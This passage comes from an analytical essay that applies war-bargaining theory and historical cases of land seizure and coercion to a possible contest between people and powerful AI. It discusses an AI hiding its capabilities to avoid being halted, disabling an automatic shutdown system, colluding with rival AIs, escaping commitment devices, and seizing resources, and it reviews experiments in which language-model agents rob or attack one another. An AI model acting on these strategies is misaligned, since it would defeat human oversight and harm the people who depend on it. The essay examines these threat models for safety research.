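A deal can also fail because one side will later have a reason to break it. Suppose the weaker side accepts 15, and then the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 99%. The stronger side could now get 94 by fighting, so it will leave the weaker side at most 6. Even if its promise of 15 was sincere, keeping it would now mean giving up at least 9 for nothing.

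A weaker side that foresees this may attack while it still has a chance. In Fearon's account, a declining state can have this motive even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept".

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a side that is gaining power can't credibly promise to take less than it could later get by fighting. This makes war unavoidable if the increase in what it could get by fighting is larger than the amount peace would save.

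To apply his condition, suppose the disputed resources yield 100 every year, a war would cost each side 5 in every later year, and both sides are very patient. The rise from 90% to 99% is worth 9 a year to the stronger side, while peace saves the two sides a combined 10. The weaker side can get 5 a year by fighting now, or as much as 6 by waiting. War is avoidable, but the second peace is worse for the weaker side than the first.

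If the stronger side's chance of winning had started at 70%, the weaker side could have got 25 a year by fighting immediately. The stronger side's best credible offer, everything for one year and 6 a year after that, would be worth only a steady 10.7 a year at a discount factor of 0.95. So peace sometimes lasts because the weaker side has already become too weak to gain by fighting.

The outcome also depends on how long the damage from war lasts. If each side lost 5 from war only once, the weaker side would do better to fight now than to wait, even with a 10% chance of winning. At a discount factor of 0.95, fighting would be worth the equivalent of 9.75 a year, compared with at most 6.2 for waiting.

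An advantage to striking first has a similar effect, because a side that waits risks letting its opponent strike first. Suppose the stronger side wins 96% of the time if it attacks first and 84% if the other side does. Each side considers what it could get by attacking first, so the stronger side wants at least 91 and the weaker side at least 11, which again adds up to more than 100.

Sometimes a deal itself shifts power between the two sides. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because its leaders thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Goldstein expects the same difficulty if people and AIs bargain over an off switch or an AI's right to improve itself, because any agreement would change who was likely to win the next dispute.

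In Fearon's later work on such bargains, as Powell describes it, the two sides never fight if each concession changes the odds only slightly. The stronger side keeps asking for just enough to leave the other indifferent between giving in and going to war. War becomes a danger when one concession changes the odds abruptly, as surrendering a mountain pass might. Goldstein worries about abrupt jumps in AI capability for this reason. Smoother progress would make war less likely, but people could still lose most of what they had through a long series of peaceful concessions.

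### Halting AI development

People might try to stop AI development before the shift happens. Suppose that stopping now would preserve a division of 15 for people and 85 for the AI. Continuing would double both the resources and the costs of a fight, while raising the AI's chance of winning to 99%. People could then keep at most 12 out of 200, so they do better by stopping. Both sides would prefer to continue and divide the 200 into 20 for people and 180 for the AI, but the AI can't convince people it would honour that division.

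Mohseni proves a general version of this result. People halt whenever the later bargain would give them less than the present one. If the AI could commit to a later division, people would halt only when no division of the later resources could leave one side better off and the other no worse off.

In a worked example, he varies how independent the AI later becomes and how much bargaining power it has. With an AI that cares nothing for people, wasteful halts happen in 65% of cases. The figure rises to 86% when the AI's alignment, or degree of care, is 0.8, because this AI treats people better at first, which gives them more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts fall to 43% of cases at an alignment of 0.99 and disappear at 0.998.

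To halt at the right time, people also need to know how capable the AI is. If they would shut down any AI they found to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whatever its attitude to people. In Mohseni's model, people therefore learn nothing about whether an AI is misaligned from finding that it has hidden its abilities. He recommends that people not base the decision to halt on capability alone.

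### What could make a promise hold

Suppose the stronger side has promised to leave the weaker side its original 40, and its chance of winning then rises to 99%. Keeping the promise gives it 60, while fighting gives it 94. The promise holds only if breaking it would reduce the stronger side's payoff by at least a further 34, or if the stronger side cannot break it.

Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt AI development, because devices built later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Acting early should get people better terms, but it doesn't ensure that the terms will last, because the device has to restrain an AI that may eventually outthink the device's designers. A convincing test would use an AI that is much more capable than the one the device was built to restrain and that has a strong incentive to escape.

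A rising power can also give up some sources of its strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. An AI might similarly leave chip factories and power stations under human control. This would protect people only while the AI couldn't seize those sites or build its own. Regular checks on how long the AI could operate without the human-controlled sites would show whether people still had leverage over it.

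People could try to bind themselves too. In Fearon's model, a declining state that could commit to fighting rather than accepting worse terms would keep its bargaining power. Salib and Goldstein's emergency system for crippling chip production could provide this commitment if it worked automatically. But an automatic system would make a false alarm very dangerous, and the AI would have a strong reason to disable it first.

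Rival AIs might protect people by punishing any AI that attacked them, but the rivals would need a reason to join the fight. Two rivals might gain more by splitting people's 40 between them. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, to make it harder for them to act together. Having many AI companies would be weak evidence that this protection works. A more informative test would give AIs from different developers a profitable chance to rob someone together, without letting them recognise it as a test, and see whether they took it.

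A third party could enforce the stronger side's promise by holding something valuable that the stronger side would lose if it broke its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure other countries if AI gave it overwhelming power. One of their more speculative ideas is to keep many American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked another country.

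Patell and Guest point out that the United States might take the chips back by force, and that a stake that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country with powerful AI. If the resources in the example grew tenfold and the weaker side had been promised 40% of them, the stronger side would need to have more than 385 at stake, instead of 34. An AI could put up a stake in the same way, but only if the holder could destroy it faster than the AI could capture it. Unannounced drills could test the holder's speed, and regular valuations would show whether the stake was still large enough.

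Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, the law can bind an AI only if another AI enforces it or the constraint is inside the AI itself. If another AI enforces the law, people need that AI to care about them. Mohseni counts an internal constraint as a form of alignment.

An AI that wanted people's trust might also make large sacrifices, such as giving away resources. Patell and Guest explain that a sacrifice a party bears whatever it does later is a poor signal of restraint, because a party that plans to attack has even more to gain from being trusted and so will make the same sacrifice.

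Removing the option to attack would be more convincing. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, and AI systems that refuse to help destroy another country. But others would have to verify that every known system had these limits and that no secret system lacked them. A restrained AI might also invent something that others could use to attack, or help build a successor without the same limits. If the limits were permanent, people might be unable to correct a mistake in them.

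Showing that such limits work would require outside experts with full access to the system to try to train the limits away and fail. The limits would also have to survive in successor systems, and inspectors would have to account for enough of the world's computing power to rule out a hidden AI.

Patell and Guest note that a promise may prevent war without being completely convincing or permanent. It only has to make the other side fear waiting less than fighting. Protecting what the weaker side owns is harder, because a promise that people wrongly believed would also keep the peace until the AI broke it.

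## Evidence from history and experiments

Both sides of the debate about AI cite the European settlement of North America. Defenders of trade note that Europeans bought furs there for centuries, and critics note that Europeans ended up owning the land. Both are right, so it is more useful to ask why Europeans traded for some things and took others.

### Furs and land

The French had more peaceful relations with Native Americans than the British did. Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, suggests that this may be because the two colonial powers wanted different things. The French mainly traded in furs, which Native trappers were much better at getting. The British mainly farmed, and they couldn't clear a forest for crops without ruining it for the people who hunted there.

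In the inequality that compares trading with taking, *G* (the gains from trade) was large for a fur trader, while *R* (what seized resources would add) was large for a farmer. This fits Grace's argument about ants, because Europeans bought skills they couldn't get by killing the people who had them and took land they could use without its owners.

Relative power is a competing explanation. Native nations around the Great Lakes dealt first with the French, then the British, then the Americans. The historian Richard White, whom Kades cites, argues that Native nations and these newcomers accommodated each other only while neither side could get its way by force. The accommodation ended once the Americans were strong enough to dictate terms. But the Americans also wanted farms more than furs, so we can't tell from this case whether Native nations lost out because they had become weaker or because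 they had become less useful.

The Cherokee were useful trading partners, but they still lost their land. Carlos, Feir and Redish note in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that Cherokee farmers were producing a surplus in the 1830s. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. But Georgia wanted the land, and prospectors had found gold on part of it. In 1835 a group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the land. The Cherokee Nation rejected the treaty as invalid, but the US Army marched the people who remained to Oklahoma.

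Officials also pressed Native communities in Michigan to move west, but only 651 of about 8,000 people went. Carlos and colleagues think this was probably because fewer settlers wanted the land. Good farmland produces a surplus for whoever holds it, so the qualities that gave the Cherokee something to sell also made removing them more tempting.

### Buying land to avoid a war

Leaders of the early United States explicitly compared the expense of buying Native American land with the expense of taking it by war. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress that an Indian war could win nothing but "the Soil they live on", and that buying it would be cheaper. Henry Knox, the secretary of war, gave the same advice in 1790. Neither man relied on the value of trading with Native Americans.

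In King Philip's War, which ended in 1676, Native forces damaged or destroyed more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony, and one in twelve of the colony's men died. In 1790 and 1791 the northern tribes crushed two American expeditions. The new American government also had little money and no standing army. So *C*, the cost of an attack, was high, and *q*, its chance of success, was well below one.

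Kades argues that the United States wanted the land at the lowest possible cost, and that it would have been more brutal if brutality had been cheaper. It had many ways to lower the price without a war. In 1763 the British Crown made itself the only lawful buyer of Native land. Congress kept that rule in 1790, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* in 1823. The rule prevented rival buyers from bidding up the price. American negotiators also bluffed, lied and made threats. Settlers spread disease and killed off the game, which left Native nations weaker and their land worth less to them.

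The resulting prices could be very low. According to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an article highly critical of the US government, the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres in 1851 for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre. That was about a twentieth of the government's usual minimum price for selling land to settlers, $1.25 an acre. The difference wasn't all profit, because the government had to survey the land and wait for buyers. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested a theory of such bargains on American treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less.

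In *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) model how violence before a sale can lower the price. Settlers choose how much violence to use, the Native nation chooses how much to resist, and the settlers then make an offer. If the nation refuses it, the two sides go to war.

Suppose the land is worth 60 to its owners, who have an even chance of keeping it in a war that would cost them 10. Fighting is worth 20 to them on average, so the settlers must offer at least 20. If the settlers first spend 5 on driving away game and burning crops, a war might cost the owners 25 instead of 10. Fighting is then worth only 5 to them, and the settlers save 15 on the price. An observer who recorded only the sale would count it as trade.

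Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo also find that outside support for the weaker side reduces violence and raises the price if it makes resistance cheaper. Their model shows how coercion could be profitable, but it doesn't measure how much of the price difference in real treaties came from coercion.

### Treaties, battles and the standing army

The best-known economic study of the choice between raiding and trading is Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994). Like Fearon, they treat war as a waste that needs a special explanation. Their explanations include disagreement about who would win, difficulty in negotiating, and cases where the people who want the war don't have to pay for it.

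The study's main evidence is a count of treaties and battles. Reason's summary, *The War-Treaty Ratio*, reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles increased sharply while treaties stopped. Truth on the Market's summary, *Raid or Trade?*, puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830.

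Anderson and McChesney give much of the blame to the standing army. Settlers who relied on a local militia had to do the fighting themselves. A standing army moved most of the cost to taxpayers elsewhere, and its officers could advance their careers through war.

For example, suppose settlers value some land at 100 and could buy it for 40 or win it in a war that costs 90. If they pay for the war themselves, buying leaves them 60 better off and fighting only 10. If taxpayers cover 80 of the 90, fighting leaves the settlers 90 better off, so they will lobby for war even though it costs the country more than twice as much as buying. Deterrence therefore depends on how much of *C* falls on whoever makes the decision. If an AI could make its owners or other AIs bear the losses from an attack, large total losses would not deter it.

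The timing of the army's growth complicates this explanation. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while the Independent Institute dates the change from militia to army to 1865. If the later date is right, battles began to outnumber treaties long before the army could have been the cause. The settler population also grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and railways were making western land more valuable. According to The American Conservative, Plains nations followed the bison herds, which made it harder for them to enforce claims to particular land and made trading more costly. Because this history happened only once, nobody can vary one of these possible causes while holding the others fixed.

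The count also treats every treaty as a peaceful trade, including the one that preceded the Cherokees' forced march. Treaties stopped partly for a reason unrelated to the army. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, after the House of Representatives complained that treaties let the Senate and the Indian Office bypass it. The government kept acquiring land by statute and presidential order.

The army may explain why later land transfers involved so much fighting, but it can't explain why Native nations were losing land in the first place. Carlos and colleagues studied 1,855 present-day counties where Native nations first gave up land between 1790 and 1871. By the end of the 1830s, the first transfer had already happened in 65% of them. The share of the total area was lower because eastern counties are smaller, but most counties in the study had their first transfer during the decades when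 treaties outnumbered battles.

Settlement is a better predictor of when land changed hands. Carlos and colleagues found that a county was more likely to change hands in a given decade if more settlers lived in a neighbouring county, even after allowing for settlers in the county itself. Part of this relationship may exist because settlers moved to places where they expected land to become available. The political scientist Arthur Spirling analysed the wording of 595 treaties and other documents from 1784 to 1911 and found that the terms became harsher over the nineteenth century, as Fearon's and Powell's models of bargaining would predict for a side that was losing power.

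Signed agreements gave little protection once power had shifted. In 1851 more than 100 Native nations in California signed treaties that gave up about 66.5 million acres and reserved about 8.5 million for themselves. The US Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost their land without payment. A Californian senator said that the reservations contained minerals and that the whole US Army couldn't keep miners out. So even a government that wanted to honor the treaties might have failed to keep its own citizens off the land.

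### Ivory that nobody had collected yet

The Santee Sioux handed over their land in 1851 and relied on the government to pay them, but it didn't pay as agreed. After a crop failure in 1862, they fought to get the land back and lost.

Leeson's study, which Thompson applied to AI, describes west central African villagers who got caravans to pay in advance. Leeson reconstructs their trade from the reports of about 20 European travellers. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. Caravans controlled the supply of guns to the interior, and most villages had no defences. Even so, by the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were supplying Angola with legal exports worth nearly $4 million a year.

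Leeson attributes this to credit, and the timing partly supports him. In the early nineteenth century the caravans mainly wanted slaves, whom a village could not keep out of sight. Portugal banned the slave trade in Angola in 1836 and slavery itself in 1858, and the caravans turned to ivory, rubber and beeswax, which villagers could leave uncollected until they had been paid. References to caravans paying in advance are rare before the middle of the century and common afterwards. However, most of the travellers Leeson cites visited after 1850, so their reports are better evidence for the later period than for the earlier one.

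The caravans kept using force after they took up trade. Many of the porters who carried the ivory were slaves, and illegal slave trading continued. When one chief couldn't repay a trader called Hassani, Hassani took ten men and ten goats. The same traders seized people, who were valuable as soon as they were captured, but bought ivory that only local hunters were likely to find. Similarly, in North America, land was seized and furs were bought.

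The villagers also had more leverage than they have in Leeson's model. A chief whose village lay across a river could keep the only canoe on his own side, and chiefs could refuse to provide guides for the next stage of the journey. Some villagers charged more than travellers could afford, which suggests that they had other customers. Travellers were more likely to write about villages that survived and traded than about villages that raiders had emptied. The reports therefore show that trade between very unequal parties was possible without a government, but not how often it failed.

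### When scarce workers attract force

Someone who can do valuable work is worth keeping alive, but may also be worth enslaving. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who live off other people's work cannot all exist together.

Suppose a family can grow 100 units of grain on unclaimed land and needs 40 to live. A landowner has to pay them 100 to work for him, because otherwise they will farm for themselves, so he makes nothing. If he can stop them from leaving, he can feed them 40 and keep 60, minus what he spends on guards. If land is scarce and workers are plentiful, competition for jobs may push wages down to 40 anyway, and he keeps 60 without using force. Landowners therefore gain the most from coercion when free workers would earn the most.

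Domar's main case was Russia, where the state tied peasants to the land as its territory expanded in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions pre-colonial West-Africa, c. 1500-c. 1900* (Austin, 2009) describes a similar setting, where land was abundant and large farms had no advantage over small ones, so people had little reason to rent land or work for wages. The slave market was the largest and most widespread of the markets for land, labour and capital.

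Western Europe after the Black Death is the standard counterexample. The plague made workers scarce and left land empty, yet serfdom declined. Domar recognised the problem and concluded that politics mattered too, since landowners need a government willing to help them hold their workers.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) explains how labor scarcity could increase or reduce coercion. In its model, an employer spends resources on "guns", which make it worse for a worker to refuse the job. Guns are most useful to an employer who wants a lot of effort. When workers become scarce, the price of what they produce rises, so employers want more effort and coerce more. But scarcity may also give workers better alternatives, such as empty land or jobs in a town, which make effort more expensive to obtain. Employers then want less effort and coerce less. Coercion increases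 only if the effect of the higher price outweighs the effect of the better alternatives.

In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie (2017) tested Domar's prediction that landlords coerce more labour where there is more land per worker. They studied 11,349 Bohemian villages in 1757, when serfdom was already established there, and found the pattern he predicted. Because all the villages were in one serf society, the study holds politics roughly constant, but it also can't explain why serfdom arose in some countries and not in others.

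*Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2020) follows 14 sugar colonies in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. Planters wanted governments to evict small farmers from public land, so that people would have to work on plantations. Where the planters lost power, fewer people went to prison and farm wages rose.

These studies qualify the idea that people will be safe as long as an AI needs them. An AI that depends heavily on people has a reason to keep them alive, but also a reason to take away the land and power that would let them refuse its terms. However, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion works less well where workers must first invest in skills useful to only one employer, since a worker who expects mistreatment won't make the investment. People in specialised jobs might therefore get better terms than people in jobs anyone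 could do.

### People in the laboratory

In laboratory games, researchers can change one condition at a time, which they can't do with historical cases. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, gave paired players unequal resources to divide between production and fighting over the joint output. When being better armed gave only a modest advantage in the fight, the poorer players fought harder and narrowed the gap. When fighting was more decisive, the richer players pulled further ahead. This supports Hirshleifer's theory that an arms advantage matters much more when *m*, the decisiveness of fighting, is high.

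In *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014), two players could fight over a prize or agree to a fair coin toss for it. If the prize is 100, the toss is worth 50 to each. A player who would win 90% of fights and spend 10 on fighting can expect 80, so a selfish player that strong should refuse the toss. As predicted, the option of a toss prevented some fights between evenly matched players. But it also reduced fighting between very unequal ones, so some of the stronger players accepted less than they could have expected from fighting.

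That restraint is encouraging, but people bring ideas about fairness into the laboratory that an AI might not share. The historical cases may not carry over to AI either, because in all of them both the stronger and weaker parties were human, needed similar food and land, and could not copy themselves.

In an experiment by McBride and Skaperdas (2014), *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, pairs could share a prize or fight, and the winner of a fight gained an advantage in later rounds. People fought more often when the game was more likely to continue. This matches the model described by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in which a single victory settles a contest for good. Thompson, as well as Salib and Goldstein, rely in different ways on an AI's long time horizon to keep the peace, and this result is a reason for caution about doing so.

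In all three experiments, the researchers set the value and cost of a victory. The results show how people respond to given payoffs, but not what an AI would gain by seizing a power station.

### Language models that can rob one another

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai and colleagues (2024) simulated a small society of nine agents, each controlled by a language model and given some food and land. The agents could farm, trade or rob, and an agent under attack could fight back or submit to the attacker in return for protection. Robbery was common at first, but over time the agents submitted to a single ruler, and most turned to farming and trade.

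This resembles Olson's account of a bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out. But Dai and colleagues designed the simulation to explore the ideas of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people would accept an absolute ruler to escape a war of all against all. They gave the agents human-like drives and made submission one of the options. The language model had also learned from human writing, some of it presumably about Hobbes. So the outcome is weak evidence that AIs with goals of their own would do the same.

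Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid where they used up energy and died when they ran out. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another. They often shared when energy was plentiful, but when it was extremely scarce, agents using some of the strongest models attacked in more than 80% of cases. That fits the concern that an AI short of electricity would want the electricity people are using, although the models had nothing real to gain and may have been imitating a familiar story.

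*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested whether language-model agents would leave enough of a shared resource for it to grow back. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, they can fish indefinitely and catch 600 tonnes a year. If they take everything at once, they get 100 tonnes in total. Most models fished the lake until it collapsed, and even the best one kept the fish from running out in fewer than 54% of runs.

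Thompson's argument that an AI would tax people instead of taking everything they have requires the same kind of restraint. The lake is a harder test in one respect, because each agent has to trust four others, whereas a dominant AI would control the whole resource. Today's models are also far more capable than those of 2024 and might manage the lake easily. But the ability to work out the best long-term catch would also let a model work out when people's land was worth more without them. A more informative experiment would give current models a choice between paying a weaker agent and robbing it, and vary how easily they could replace that agent's work.
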